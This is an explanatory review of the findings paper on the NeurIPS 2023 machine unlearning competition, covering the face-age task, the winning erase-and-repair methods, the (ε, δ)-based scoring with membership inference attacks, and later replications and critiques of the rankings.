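# "Are we making progress in unlearning?": the findings paper on the NeurIPS 2023 machine unlearning competition

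## The competition and the methods that the paper analyzes

Machine unlearning aims to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain examples. The examples to be removed form the forget set, and all the other training examples form the retain set. In 2023, researchers from Google and several universities and institutes ran the first competition on this problem at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Their analysis of the results, *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024), appeared in June 2024. They re-ran seven of the eight best entries and compared them with methods from the literature to assess whether the field was making progress.

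### Why anyone would remove training data

The usual motive for unlearning is privacy. European and Californian law let people ask a company to erase their personal data, which is easy to do in a database but harder in a trained model. In *Announcing the first Machine Unlearning Challenge*, Pedregosa and Triantafillou (2023) noted that a person's data can influence a model long after the database record is gone. They added that this influence can sometimes be detected by a membership inference attack, which tries to tell from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training data. Ken Liu, in *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (2024), compares training data to a cheesecake that can't be returned because someone has already eaten it.

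In a talk titled *Are we making progress in machine unlearning?*, the paper's lead author, Triantafillou (2024), lists other reasons for unlearning: wrong labels discovered only after training, examples that an attacker has tampered with, outdated facts and expired data licenses.

The obvious remedy is to discard the model and train a new one from scratch on the retain set. Nothing in the forget set can have influenced this retrained model, which is why researchers use it as the reference for all other methods. The trouble is the cost. Large models are expensive to train once, let alone again after every deletion request. An unlearning method therefore starts from the original model, the one trained on all the data, and modifies it. The result is the unlearned model, and the closer it comes to what retraining would have produced, the better. (Training involves chance, in the starting values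 of the network and in the order of the data, so retraining yields a slightly different model each time. The comparison is really between two spreads of models.)

Exact unlearning reproduces the result of retraining perfectly. For deep neural networks, the only known way to do this is to retrain at least part of the system. An engineer can, for example, divide the training data among several smaller models, combine their predictions, and later retrain only the models that used the deleted examples. But if the forget set has examples in every part of the data, this takes as much computation as retraining from scratch, and the combined models may also be less accurate than other designs. Approximate unlearning, the subject of the competition, takes less computation than retraining and aims only to come close to its result. It usually has no proven guarantee, because most existing proofs cover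 models with a much simpler mathematical structure than deep networks.

Without a guarantee, somebody has to measure how much a method has removed, and in 2023 researchers did not agree on how. Some papers reported accuracy on the forget set, others the distance to the retrained model, and others the error rate of a membership inference attack, so their methods could not be compared directly. The organizers wanted to encourage people to invent better algorithms and to start a debate on rigorous evaluation by proposing their own test. Fourteen of the paper's fifteen authors are listed as organizers in the 2023 announcement, so most of the people assessing the progress also helped design the test.

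### The task and the rules

The organizers imagined a company that has trained an age predictor on photographs of faces and then receives requests from some of the people photographed to delete their data. The images came from CASIA-SURF, a dataset for detecting fake faces shown to a camera, which two of the organizers helped build. Each image is labeled with one of ten age groups. The model is a ResNet-18, a fairly small and very common image classifier with 18 layers. After 30 epochs of training (30 passes through the data), it correctly classified 98.98% of the training images and 96.43% of the test images.

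The forget set held about 2% of the training images. The organizers split the data by person, so all the images of one individual were in either the forget set or the retain set, which matches a real deletion request. The mix of ages is odder, because the forget set contains only the first two of the ten age groups, and nearly all of it belongs to the first, which is also by far the most common group overall. The contest therefore tested removing a few people from the best-represented part of the dataset, and provided little evidence about removing rare cases.

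Kaggle, a website for data science contests, hosted the competition. Participants in Kaggle contests normally download the data and submit predictions, but in this one they submitted code and never saw the face images, the original model or the retrained models. They could practice with the starting kit of the NeurIPS 2023 Machine Unlearning Challenge, which included a ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, a public set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. The NeurIPS Unlearning Competition's *Evaluation for the NeurIPS Machine Unlearning Competition* (2023) gave the general form of the score, a measure of forgetting multiplied by a measure of accuracy. The organizers did not disclose which attacks they would run on the models, or the function that turns a model's output into a number for those attacks, so that nobody could tailor an algorithm to them.

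The scoring system ran each algorithm 512 times, always from the same original model, and rejected any entry that needed more than eight hours in total, or about 56 seconds per run. The organizers wanted a limit of roughly 20% of the time that retraining takes, although Triantafillou, Pedregosa and colleagues give the figure as 10% in their slides, *Machine Unlearning*.

During the contest, a public leaderboard showed teams their scores, and they could adjust their algorithms accordingly. For the final ranking, the organizers randomly divided the data into a new forget set and retain set and scored every entry again on a private leaderboard, which decided the prizes. The new split guards against algorithms that happen to suit one particular forget set, but not against algorithms that suit this dataset, network or scoring method, since those stayed the same.

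The competition accepted submissions from September 11 to November 30, 2023. It drew 1,338 people from 72 countries, 500 of whom had never entered a competition before. They formed 1,121 teams (the paper's abstract rounds this to "nearly 1,200") and made 1,923 submissions. About 40% of the leaderboard beat the simple baseline that the organizers supplied, although they had feared that nobody would. The baseline just trains the original model a little longer on the retain set.

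### Erase, then repair

Most of the leading entries have two phases. An "erase" phase damages the original model to remove the influence of the forget set, and a "repair" phase then trains the damaged model until it works well again. Triantafillou and colleagues treat this division as a convenient simplification, because further training on the retain set also erases the forget set's influence. A neural network tends to lose whatever its training no longer reinforces, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

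Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower a loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are. The standard loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, which grows as the model gives less probability to the correct class. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Gradient descent uses it to lower the loss, and gradient ascent uses it to raise the loss. Finetuning is a short period of further training. The entries below have the names used in the paper, which come from the teams.

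Fanchuan, the winner, first goes through the forget set once and pushes the model's predictions toward a uniform distribution, in which all ten age groups get the same probability. In each of eight rounds, it then pairs every batch of the forget set with a random batch from the retain set and uses gradient ascent on a contrastive loss to drive the model's outputs for the two batches apart. Each round ends with one epoch of training on the retain set with ordinary cross-entropy. Larger batches saved the team enough time to run eight rounds instead of six. The first step alone goes well past the target, because a retrained model classifies 85.6% of the faces in the forget set correctly. The later training on the retain set therefore has to bring the unlearned model's accuracy on those faces back to a similar level.

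Kookmin, in second place, uses the forget set only to decide which weights to reset. It adds the gradients from ascent on the forget set to those from descent on an equally large random sample of the retain set, which amounts to subtracting one set's gradient from the other's. When the result for a weight is close to zero, training on either set would change that weight in much the same way. The team reasoned that finetuning on the retain set would therefore preserve what the weight had learned from the forget set. So the method takes the 30% of convolutional weights (those in the layers that scan the image for patterns) with the smallest combined gradients and resets them to random values. It then finetunes the network on the retain set for five epochs. The reset weights learn at the full rate and the remaining convolutional weights at a tenth of it, so finetuning mostly changes the reset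 weights.

Seif, which came third, adds random noise to all the convolutional weights at once, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.6. This takes almost no time and leaves nearly all of the time budget for repair, which is four epochs of finetuning on the retain set. During repair, images from the most common age group count fully toward the loss and all others count at only 0.05, so batches with many common-group images change the model more. Just before the fourth epoch, the method adds much weaker noise, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Seif Eddine Achour, the entrant, objects in the slides by Triantafillou and colleagues that the retrained model is not always the ideal one, and that similarity to it is a poor indicator of unlearning.

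Sebastian, the fourth-place method, comes closest to starting over. In the convolutional and fully connected layers, it resets the 99% of weights with the smallest absolute values to fresh starting values. The remaining 1% evidently carry enough of what the network has learned for a short repair to succeed, since the submitted version finetunes on the retain set for just 3.2 epochs. Its loss has two parts. One is cross-entropy, with extra weight for rare age groups. The other penalizes the squared difference between the entropy of the model's predictions and that of the original model's predictions on the same image. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the age groups, so this part keeps the unlearned model about as confident as the original. Sebastian Oleszko, who wrote the entry, stressed that careful tuning mattered a great deal for the score, and he tuned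 on the public leaderboard.

The other three entries use variations of the same steps. Amnesiacs resets the first convolutional layer and the final, fully connected layer. It then trains the network for three epochs to match the original model's predictions on separate validation images (a technique called distillation), and for three more on the retain set with a mixture of cross-entropy and distillation. Sun resets only the final layer, then finetunes on the retain set for several epochs, adding fresh noise to randomly chosen layers before each one. It finishes with a few epochs without noise. Forget alternates between resetting a random selection of layers and training the network to reproduce the original model's outputs on retain-set images with added noise.

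Only two of these seven entries, Fanchuan and Kookmin, use the forget set, and Kookmin uses it only to choose weights. The other five erase part of the network, more or less regardless of which examples must be forgotten, and rebuild it from permitted data. In effect, they are shortened versions of retraining from scratch that finish within a minute because they start from a partly useful network.

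Randomness also helped some of the methods. The score compares the spread of 512 unlearned models with the spread of 512 retrained ones, and a method that turns the same original model into nearly the same result every time will produce too narrow a spread. The team behind Forget ran into this problem, as Ahn, Lee and colleagues recount in *NeurIPS 2023 Competition*. They first chose the layers to reset by Fisher information, an estimate of how much each parameter matters to the model's output. This selected the same layers in every run and scored 0.0486, slightly worse than plain finetuning at 0.0496. Choosing layers at random raised the score to 0.0617. Repeating the cycle of reset and repair helped more, and in a later version, going from one cycle to three raised the score from 0.0680 to 0.0856. It is hard to say how much of the gain from random choice reflects better forgetting in any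 single model. Some of it may come from the contest's use of one original model for all 512 runs, which meant that any variety had to come from the algorithm.

### The missing fifth place and the methods from the literature

The paper analyzes the top eight entries except the fifth, which the organizers could not reproduce. That entry, by the team toshi_k & marvelworld, used two methods, each for about half of the 512 runs. The first transposes the weights in the convolutional layers, swapping the rows and columns of each small grid of numbers, and then retrains the network. The second finetunes the model on invented labels that imitate the mistakes a retrained model makes on the forget set. The omission is a pity because *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) later found the transposing method to be among the most reliable in a wider benchmark.

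For comparison, Triantafillou and colleagues added the competition's baseline and five methods from earlier research. Two of the five, NegGrad+ and SCRUB, come from a previous paper by four of the same authors, so the competition entries were meant to outperform some of those authors' own work.

- Finetune, the baseline, continues to train the original model on the retain set and relies on catastrophic forgetting to do the rest.
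- NegGrad+ performs gradient ascent on the forget set and gradient descent on the retain set simultaneously.
- SCRUB keeps a fixed copy of the original model, the "teacher", and trains a second copy to differ from it on the forget set and agree with it on the retain set.
- Random Label gives every example in the forget set a random label and finetunes the model on those labels. The organizers added a repair phase on the retain set, to match the competition entries.
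- SalUn is a version of Random Label that changes only the weights with large gradients on the forget set and leaves the others alone.
- L1 Sparse finetunes on the retain set with an extra penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which drives many of them toward zero.

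## How the paper measures forgetting

The organizers used tools from differential privacy to compare the distribution of unlearned models with that of retrained ones. Differential privacy is a mathematical theory of how much a program's output can reveal about any one person's data.

### The definition

Let R be any set of possible models, for instance all those that put a particular face in the right age group with more than 90% confidence. Triantafillou and colleagues call a method (ε, δ)-unlearning if two inequalities hold for every such set:

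Pr[retrained model is in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearned model is in R] + δ

Pr[unlearned model is in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model is in R] + δ

For any given property, the probability that retraining produces a model with that property is at most e^ε times the probability that unlearning does, plus a small allowance δ. The same bound holds with retraining and unlearning swapped. If ε and δ are both 0, the two methods produce the same distribution of models and the unlearning is exact. The factor e^ε is 1.65 when ε is 0.5, 7.4 when ε is 2, and about 400 when ε is 6.

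Both inequalities are necessary. Suppose a method usually does as well as retraining but returns the original model unchanged one time in ten. It could satisfy the first inequality with an ε of only about 0.1, but it would fail the second because retraining almost never produces a model like the original.

Differential privacy applies the same kind of comparison to training itself. A training algorithm is differentially private if adding or removing any one example barely changes the distribution of models it produces, with ε and δ setting how much change is allowed. A group version covers adding or removing up to k examples. According to the NeurIPS Unlearning Competition's 2023 document, a model with the group guarantee needs no unlearning for forget sets of up to k examples, since leaving it unchanged already satisfies the definition. But such a strong guarantee may reduce accuracy more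 than unlearning requires.

Differential privacy must hold for every dataset, and the earlier definitions of unlearning that the organizers drew on must hold for every dataset and every forget set. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) still uses a definition that must hold for every forget set. The organizers fixed one dataset and one forget set to match the contest. This makes their definition much easier to test by experiment but also weaker, as they acknowledge, so a good ε for one group of people gives no guarantee for the next group that asks for deletion.

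### Estimating ε from an attacker's mistakes

Because nobody can check every possible set of models, the organizers imagine an attacker who receives a single model and has to guess whether it is unlearned or retrained. The attacker's false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unlearned models it mistakes for retrained ones, and its false negative rate (FNR) is the share of retrained models it mistakes for unlearned ones.

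These rates lead directly to ε. Let R be the set of models that the attacker calls retrained. A retrained model falls in R with probability 1 − FNR, and an unlearned model with probability FPR, so the first inequality becomes

1 − FNR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

The attacker calls all other models unlearned. Applied to those, the second inequality becomes

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × FNR + δ.

Solving each line for ε gives two lower limits. Both must hold, so the estimate is the larger one:

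ε = max{ ln[(1 − δ − FPR) / FNR], ln[(1 − δ − FNR) / FPR] }.

For example, suppose δ is close to 0 and the attacker mistakes 10% of the unlearned models for retrained ones and 20% of the retrained models for unlearned ones. The first term is ln(0.90 / 0.20) = ln 4.5 = 1.50, and the second is ln(0.80 / 0.10) = ln 8 = 2.08. The estimate is the larger term, 2.08. The ratio in that term is 8 because the attacker answers "retrained" eight times as often for retrained models as for unlearned ones. If the attacker tosses a coin instead, both error rates are 0.50 and the estimate is ln 1 = 0.

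If the error rates were known exactly, any attack would give a lower bound on the true ε, and a better attack might raise that bound. The organizers only had error rates from a limited number of models, so even the lower bound is uncertain. Their 2023 document describes a stricter version, which replaces the measured rates with conservative bounds at a chosen confidence level. They used the plain estimates to save computation and kept the stricter version as an option for the top entries. *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026) presents a more recent strict test, which checks whether there is statistically significant evidence that two sets of observations come from different distributions.

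### From one face to a final score

A network has far too many weights to attack them directly in practice, so the organizers look at the models' outputs on the forget set. They produce N unlearned and N retrained models, where N was 512 in the contest and 1,024 in most of the later experiments. They run every model on the same forget-set image and record p, the probability that the model assigns to the correct age group.

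They then convert this number, p, to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)). Confident models produce probabilities clustered just below 1, and the logit spreads these out, so 0.99 and 0.999 become 4.6 and 6.9. It also brings the distribution of values closer to a bell curve. Each image now has two sets of N numbers, one from the unlearned models and one from the retrained models.

The simplest attack on these piles uses one threshold, assigning every value above it to the pile with the larger median and every value below it to the other. This works badly when the two piles have the same center but one is much narrower, which happened with some methods, including Sebastian. The organizers therefore added attacks with two thresholds, which assign the values in between to the narrower pile. They decided against three or more because a more complicated rule might fit random quirks of a particular sample.

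The organizers try many thresholds of both kinds and keep the attack with the highest ε, reasoning that good unlearning has to withstand the strongest attack. They use the same models to choose the attack and to measure its success, which can make the attack look too strong. They later checked this with fresh models. If an attack makes no mistakes, they set ε to infinity.

The procedure is repeated for each image. Some faces are harder to classify than others, so their values lie in different ranges, and pooling them would make the comparison less clear. Two methods with a similar overall ε can also differ greatly on individual images.

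Each ε is then converted to points. An ε below 0.5 is worth 1 point, and the points halve with each further step of 0.5, so an ε from 0.5 up to 1.0 is worth 0.5 points. The forgetting quality, or F-score, is the average of these points over the forget set. The organizers preferred bins to a plain average of the ε values because bins are less sensitive to noise.

The formula in the 2024 paper does not quite match this scale. It awards 2 / 2^n points, where n is ε / 0.5 rounded down. For the example above, 2.08 / 0.5 is 4.16, so n is 4 and the image earns 2 / 16 = 0.125 points. But the accompanying text numbers the bins from 1, which makes n equal to 5 and the reward 2 / 32 = 0.0625. The points listed for the first four bins in the 2023 document agree with the text. In *Evaluation code for the NeurIPS 2023 Machine Unlearning competition*, Triantafillou, Pedregosa and colleagues refer users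 to that document for the definition, so 0.0625 is almost certainly the intended value. The discrepancy does not affect the rankings, since numbering the bins from 0 would double every score.

The scale also makes contest scores look low. A method whose ε is between 2.0 and 2.5 on every image has an F-score of 0.0625, and the team behind Forget was working with scores between 0.05 and 0.09.

The final score takes accuracy into account:

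final score = F × (retain accuracy, unlearned / retrained) × (test accuracy, unlearned / retrained).

Suppose the F-score is 0.0625, and the unlearned models reach 97% accuracy on the retain set and 90% on the test set, compared with 99% and 96% for the retrained models. The final score is 0.0625 × 0.98 × 0.94, or about 0.057. Moving every image down by one bin would double this score, while a method would have to lose about 30% of its accuracy on both sets to halve it. A team could therefore gain by giving up some accuracy for better forgetting.

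### What a good score can hide

The attacks use one number per image, so they would miss any traces of the forget set that survive in the probabilities of the other nine age groups, in the intermediate layers or in the weights. *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning* (2024) proposes estimating how much information the intermediate features still carry about the forgotten labels. The organizers defend their choice partly by citing earlier research in which access to the weights did not always improve the attack. That is a fair reason to use a test that needs less computation, but a low ε still means only that these attacks detected little.

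The number of models also limits the range the test can measure. With N models of each kind, the smallest nonzero error rate is 1/N, so the largest finite estimate is about ln N, which is 6.2 for 512 models and 6.9 for 1,024. The test cannot distinguish between degrees of poor forgetting above that value.

The paper's method is also limited by testing each image separately, since weak clues from many images can add up. Sarmasarkar and colleagues designed an audit that combines these clues. They divide some of the data into batches, train on a random half of the batches and then unlearn that half. An attacker who sees only the unlearned model has to guess which batches it once trained on. With more batches, a run of correct guesses can establish a higher ε.

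On small images (CIFAR-100) and text by Shakespeare, methods without a proven guarantee often had lower bounds on ε above 50 or 60. These methods included finetuning on the retain set, which is essentially the contest's baseline. Methods with a guarantee had very small bounds. These figures are not directly comparable with the contest's, because this attacker also knows the starting weights and the order of the training data, and this ε describes the whole model rather than its output on one image. Still, the contest's estimate cannot go much above 6, so it may miss a great deal.

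A smaller problem is the treatment of attacks with exactly one error rate of zero, for which the formula would give an infinite ε. The organizers assume that the zero occurs by chance because there are too few models, and they discard the attack. This favors the unlearning method, though usually not by much. Suppose that half of 512 retrained models lie above some threshold and no unlearned model does. The organizers would discard this attack, but lowering the threshold until one unlearned model lies above it gives an ε of at least ln(0.5 × 512), or about 5.5, which is close to the ceiling.

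The averaging is more worrying, because it can give the same score to methods with very different results for the people who asked for deletion. A method with an ε of 2.2 on every image would have an F-score of 0.0625, and so would one that has an ε below 0.5 on one image in sixteen and fails completely on the other fifteen.

The organizers considered using the highest ε in the forget set instead of the average, but they feared that it would be too pessimistic and would make most methods look the same. Their later results support the second concern. Some images had an ε close to the maximum of about 6 under all twelve methods they examined, so ranking by the highest ε would have barely separated those methods. The average is therefore a sensible way to rank contestants, but it is a weak measure of privacy because a good average does not protect a person whose photograph is among the worst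 cases.

### An alternative based on a game

In *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, Tu, Hu and Ma (2024) objected that the organizers' measure lacks what they call grounding, a guarantee that retraining gets a perfect score, and that it needs separate attacks for every example in the forget set. Their paper first appeared in April 2024, two months before the competition findings, so they were responding to the 2023 document. (The final version came out at NeurIPS 2025 as *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*.) They left the organizers' measure out of their experiments because they considered the separate attacks too time-consuming, so they never showed that their own measure does better. They also call the organizers' estimate "rather rigorous" elsewhere in the paper.

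The objection about grounding is partly right. The definition gives retraining a perfect result, because two identical spreads have an ε of 0 under any attack, but the estimate from a finite number of models does not. Suppose a method matches retraining exactly, so that each of the highest values for an image is equally likely to come from either pile. The chance that two of the top three come from the pile with the larger median and one from the other is three in eight. A threshold just below those three values then gives an ε of ln 2, or 0.69, and the image loses half its points. The lowest values can produce the same result with a similar chance, and the organizers keep the strongest attack they find. If they try thresholds this extreme, even a perfect method would lose points on many images by chance. This is less of a problem for comparing methods than for reading a score as a distance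 from perfection.

Producing hundreds of models takes far more computation than moving a threshold along a list of numbers. The released code saves the retrained models so that later evaluations can reuse them. Triantafillou and colleagues nevertheless concede that checking a method defeats the purpose of approximate unlearning if it takes much more computation than retraining.

Tu and colleagues propose a game modeled on those that cryptographers use to define security. They randomly divide the data into a retain set, a forget set and a test set, the last two of equal size. One player trains a model on the retain and forget sets and then unlearns the forget set. The other player, the attacker, receives the unlearned model and some examples. These come either all from the forget set or all from the test set, and the attacker has to say which. The attacker's advantage is the difference between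 how often they answer "forget set" when the examples come from the forget set and how often they give that answer when the examples come from the test set, averaged over all possible splits of the data. A method's score is 1 minus the advantage of the best attacker.

Retraining always scores exactly 1 in this game. A retrained model has seen neither the forget set nor the test set. An attacker may still be biased, for instance because one set contains more unusual pictures, but every split has a counterpart in which the two sets are swapped, so the biases cancel out.

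Averaging over all splits is infeasible, so the practical version, the swap test, uses one split and its counterpart. This keeps the guarantee for retraining. Tu and colleagues prove that if the test instead used two splits chosen at random, then under mild conditions a simple attacker could have the maximum advantage against any method, including retraining.

In Tu and colleagues' main experiment, on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, retraining scored 0.993, the best approximate method 0.888, and SalUn 0.689. Doing no unlearning scored 0.587, slightly more than two of the methods they tried. They attribute this partly to the weakness of existing attacks, which test one example at a time. The swap test therefore places retraining near 1 but does not place an unchanged model near 0, and like the organizers' measure, it depends on the strength of the attacks.

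They also prove that a method with an (ε, δ) guarantee for every forget set scores at least 4(1 − δ) / (e^ε + 1) − 1. With δ at 0, this bound falls below zero once ε exceeds ln 3, or about 1.10, so it guarantees nothing for an ε of 2.08. The smallest ε in their own experiments was 50, so those experiments could confirm that scores fall as ε rises but could not test the bound.

The two measures also suit different forget sets. Tu and colleagues choose their forget set uniformly at random and acknowledge that their theorems do not easily extend to other choices, such as removing a whole class. The contest's forget set came almost entirely from one age group. The organizers' measure works for such a set without adjustment because it compares unlearned and retrained models on the same images, so the forget set does not have to resemble the test set.

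## Repeated experiments on the competition's own dataset

After the contest, Triantafillou and colleagues retested seven of the eight best entries on the CASIA-SURF faces, using the teams' submitted settings. They drew a new forget set so that no team could have tuned its entry to the set. They also used more models than in the contest and repeated the scoring many times, partly to find out whether the contest's low-compute test had been good enough.

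### What a better test costs

Each repetition compares N unlearned models with N retrained ones and produces one F-score. The organizers mostly set N to 1,024 and ran 20 repetitions to get a confidence interval. Full, the version that needs the most compute, uses new original and retrained models in every repetition, 20,480 of each in total. Only this version gives 20 independent scores, so the organizers treated it as the standard for judging the others.

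Training this many models takes a long time, even with a small network. In *An experimental study to compare the performance of machine unlearning methods*, Shibata, Murakami and Yamauchi (2025) re-ran the top five entries and needed 57 seconds to retrain the network on one graphics card. At that speed, training the 40,960 models for Full would take 27 days, not counting the time to run the unlearning methods.

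The cheaper versions save time by using the same models more than once:

| Version | Original models | Retrained models | What changes between repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 20,480 | 20,480 | Everything |
| Bootstrapping | 8,192 | 8,192 | The random draw from a fixed pool |
| Reuse-N-N | 1,024 | 1,024 | The unlearning runs |
| Reuse-N-1 | 1 | 1,024 | The unlearning runs |
| Contest (Reuse-N-1 with N = 512) | 1 | 512 | Nothing, as there was only one repetition |

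Bootstrapping, a standard statistical technique, draws many samples from one. The organizers built a pool of 8,192 triplets, each with an original, an unlearned and a retrained model, and drew 1,024 triplets at random for every repetition. The same triplet could come up more than once. This saved 60% of the training, and the results came fairly close to those of Full. Smaller pools did worse, and drawing more often from the same pool did not help because it added no new models.

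Reuse-N-N needs 5% as many models as Full. It trains 1,024 models of each kind once and reruns the unlearning method on the same original models in each repetition. Reuse-N-1 starts every unlearning run from a single original model.

### Which rankings held

The order of the methods by F-score was the same in every version except Reuse-N-1, and the scores were similar. Reuse-N-1 underestimated Fanchuan's F-score. The organizers point out that Fanchuan is the most deterministic entry because it adds no explicit noise. When it starts from a single original model, its unlearned models may therefore vary too little to match the variation among retrained ones, especially if that original model is an unlucky choice.

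This complicates the contest's result, because the contest used Reuse-N-1 and Fanchuan won. Either Fanchuan won even though Reuse-N-1 put it at a disadvantage, or the contest's original model happened to suit it. More repetitions would not have shown which explanation is right, because under Reuse-N-1 they all share one original model, so their scores can be close to each other and still be wrong.

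Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, worked out how much this matters for simpler measures such as accuracy. If a researcher trains I original models and unlearns J times from each, the variance of the average result is

(1 / I) × (V_train + V_unlearn / J),

where V_train is the variance that comes from the original model and V_unlearn the variance that comes from the unlearning run. Raising J shrinks only the second term. To estimate both terms, they trained a ResNet-18 on small images 75 times and ran each unlearning method ten times from every trained model. For most methods V_train was the larger. For a method called UNSIR, the two variances of the accuracy on the forgotten class averaged 38.6 and 22.9. With those values, ten runs from one original model leave a standard error of 6.4 percentage points,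 while one run from each of ten models brings it down to 2.5.

The main experiments by Lanyon and colleagues removed whole classes and included no contest entries, so their numbers do not carry over to the face dataset, but their general point does. It may matter even more for the F-score, which also depends on the spread of the models. They describe the experiments by Triantafillou and colleagues as using only one original model, which is true of the contest and of Reuse-N-1 but not of Full or Reuse-N-N.

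The organizers also checked whether their attacks were overfitted to the models used to design them. They chose the thresholds on 1,024 models of each kind and measured the error rates on another 1,024, smoothing the second set of values to avoid error rates of exactly zero. The F-scores rose somewhat, as expected if the original attacks had been too strong, but the methods' ranking did not change. Some of the rise may come from the smoothing, which makes neighboring groups of values overlap more.

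In another check they kept 1,024 models for choosing the thresholds and varied the number used to measure the error rates. With more models the average F-scores fell slightly, well within the confidence intervals, and the order again stayed the same. This is reassuring only about the number of models used to measure the error rates. They did not vary the number used to choose the thresholds, and the contest used 512 for that.

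All these checks concern variations of one measure. The variations all use the same dataset, the same network and a single number per image, so any fault in those choices affects every version. The checks also don't show that the contest ranked the teams correctly.

### The leaderboard and the new results

Sebastian and Forget, which had finished fourth and eighth in the contest, had the two best F-scores in the new experiments. The contest ranked teams by final score, which also includes accuracy, so the two rankings can differ. But the forget set, the original models and the number of models had also changed, and these results do not show which change mattered most.

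Chance probably affected the original ranking too, because the contest scored each entry only once on the private leaderboard. The organizers' slides illustrate how much one score can vary. The fifth-placed team entered two nearly identical mixtures of its two methods. One used the first method for 246 models and the second for 266, and the other reversed the numbers. Triantafillou and colleagues list their private scores as 0.0785 and 0.0756. Swapping the method for 20 of 512 models can hardly explain a gap of 4%. For the better of Forget's two algorithms, Ahn and colleagues report an average score of 0.0939, plus or minus 0.0065, and a best score of 0.1020.

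The Japanese replication also produced a different winner. Shibata and colleagues applied the contest's measure to the same face dataset, with a forget set of 2%, and adjusted only the settings for finetuning. They used the method that transposes the weights to represent the fifth-placed team.

| Method | Final score | Test accuracy | Accuracy on the forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian | 0.087 | 86.1% | 86.6% |
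| Fanchuan | 0.081 | 94.1% | 89.3% |
| Kookmin | 0.074 | 91.0% | 86.6% |
| Seif | 0.071 | 89.7% | 85.9% |
| Transposed weights | 0.049 | 93.2% | 85.8% |
| Retraining | – | 95.8% | 85.6% |

The order matches the leaderboard, except that Sebastian rises from fourth to first. The gap of 0.003 between Kookmin and Seif is about as large as the one between the two nearly identical mixtures, so it is little evidence that either method is better.

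The organizers' paper doesn't give enough evidence for Shibata and colleagues' conclusion that the measure depends on the number of models. They read the paper as putting Fanchuan first with 512 models and Sebastian first with 1,024, but the results with 1,024 models also came from a different forget set and from many original models instead of one. And the order did not change when the organizers varied the number of models used to measure the error rates.

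The ranking changed in a second experiment by Shibata and colleagues, which used a smaller forget set of 0.5% of the same dataset. Seif came first with a final score of 0.025, Fanchuan followed with 0.012, and Sebastian dropped from first place to last with 0.001. The size of the forget set may not be the only reason. Shibata and colleagues trained each model until its accuracy leveled off, so Sebastian's repair phase took 48 seconds instead of 7. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a ranking for one forget set will hold for another, even within the same dataset.

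### Against the older methods

The paper bases its claim of progress mainly on a comparison of the seven entries with the five methods from the literature. The organizers used Full with N = 1,024 and ten repetitions. Several entries beat the existing methods on both the F-score and the final score.

This comparison is only fair if the older methods are tuned carefully, and the organizers did this. For four of the five, they tried all 27 combinations of three values for each of three settings, such as the learning rate and the number of epochs. L1 Sparse has only two relevant settings, so they tried three values for one and five for the other. They scored every combination ten times under Reuse-N-N with N = 512 and kept the one with the best average final score, the same measure used to compare the methods. They call this optimistic, since few people could choose settings that way in practice.

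The search was still rather narrow. For NegGrad+, SCRUB and Random Label, at least one of the best values lay at the edge of the search range, so a wider search might have found something better. NegGrad+ did best with one epoch, the fewest tried, and a weight of 0.99999 on the retain set, the highest tried. At that weight, gradient ascent on the forget set has very little effect, so the tuned method is close to the Finetune baseline, which also trains for one epoch at the same learning rate.

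The organizers acknowledge a larger imbalance. The entrants had spent up to eleven weeks improving their algorithms against this score, whereas the inventors of the older methods had often worked with other measures and uses in mind. Trying twenty-seven combinations of settings cannot make up for that, because it leaves the design of the algorithm unchanged. The seven entries were also among the best from more than a thousand teams. So the comparison is good evidence that the contest produced better algorithms for this task and score, but weaker evidence that they are better at unlearning in general.

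### Forgetting against accuracy

The methods that forget well do not always keep the model useful. Sebastian has the best F-score but loses the most when the organizers take accuracy into account. They find this unsurprising because the method resets 99% of the weights. SCRUB has high accuracy on both the retain set and the test set but a low F-score. Kookmin and Seif keep their accuracy on the retain set but lose accuracy on the test set, which contains new faces. Forget is less accurate on the retain set than on the test set, which is unusual because models normally do better on images they have trained on.

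The final score multiplies the F-score by the two accuracy ratios, which hides most of these differences. A 5% loss of accuracy on the retain set lowers the score exactly as much as a 5% loss on the test set, although a company that uses the model on new customers would care far more about the test set. The organizers acknowledged in their 2023 document that any single score would be "unavoidably lossy" and planned to look at the parts separately after the contest.

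The penalty is mild in Shibata and colleagues' results. Sebastian's accuracy on new faces was 86.1%, compared with 95.8% for retraining, so it made more than three times as many mistakes, but the formula only multiplies its score by 0.90. Sebastian still led Fanchuan by 7%, down from the 17% it would have led by without that factor.

Suppose a method has an F-score of 0.09. If one image in fifty improves from an ε of 0.6 to 0.4, the F-score rises to 0.10, enough to offset a 10% drop in test accuracy. Very few users would accept that trade-off. SCRUB, by contrast, can gain almost nothing from its good accuracy, because multiplying a low F-score by a ratio close to 1 barely changes it.

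The formula also doesn't cap the accuracy ratios. In the experiment with the smaller forget set, Kookmin reached a test accuracy of 98.1%, compared with 94.4% for retraining, which raises its final score by 4%. Higher accuracy is desirable, but it also makes the model less like a retrained one. Shibata and colleagues think researchers still need to discuss how to treat such cases.

### Swapping the repair phases

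If the erase and repair phases work independently, combining the best of each might produce a better algorithm. The organizers tested this by replacing the ordinary finetuning in Kookmin and Fanchuan with Seif's repair phase, which gives most weight to images from the most common age group. They adjusted the learning rate to keep its average the same and left all other settings alone, so that any change in the results would come from the weighting.

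Kookmin improved slightly, while Fanchuan got worse and its scores varied more between repetitions. The organizers suspect that Fanchuan is less stable because it switches between erasing and repairing in every round, whereas Kookmin erases once and then repairs. They also did the reverse and gave Seif an ordinary repair phase. This lowered its scores slightly, but within the confidence intervals, so Seif's weighting is probably not the main reason for its success.

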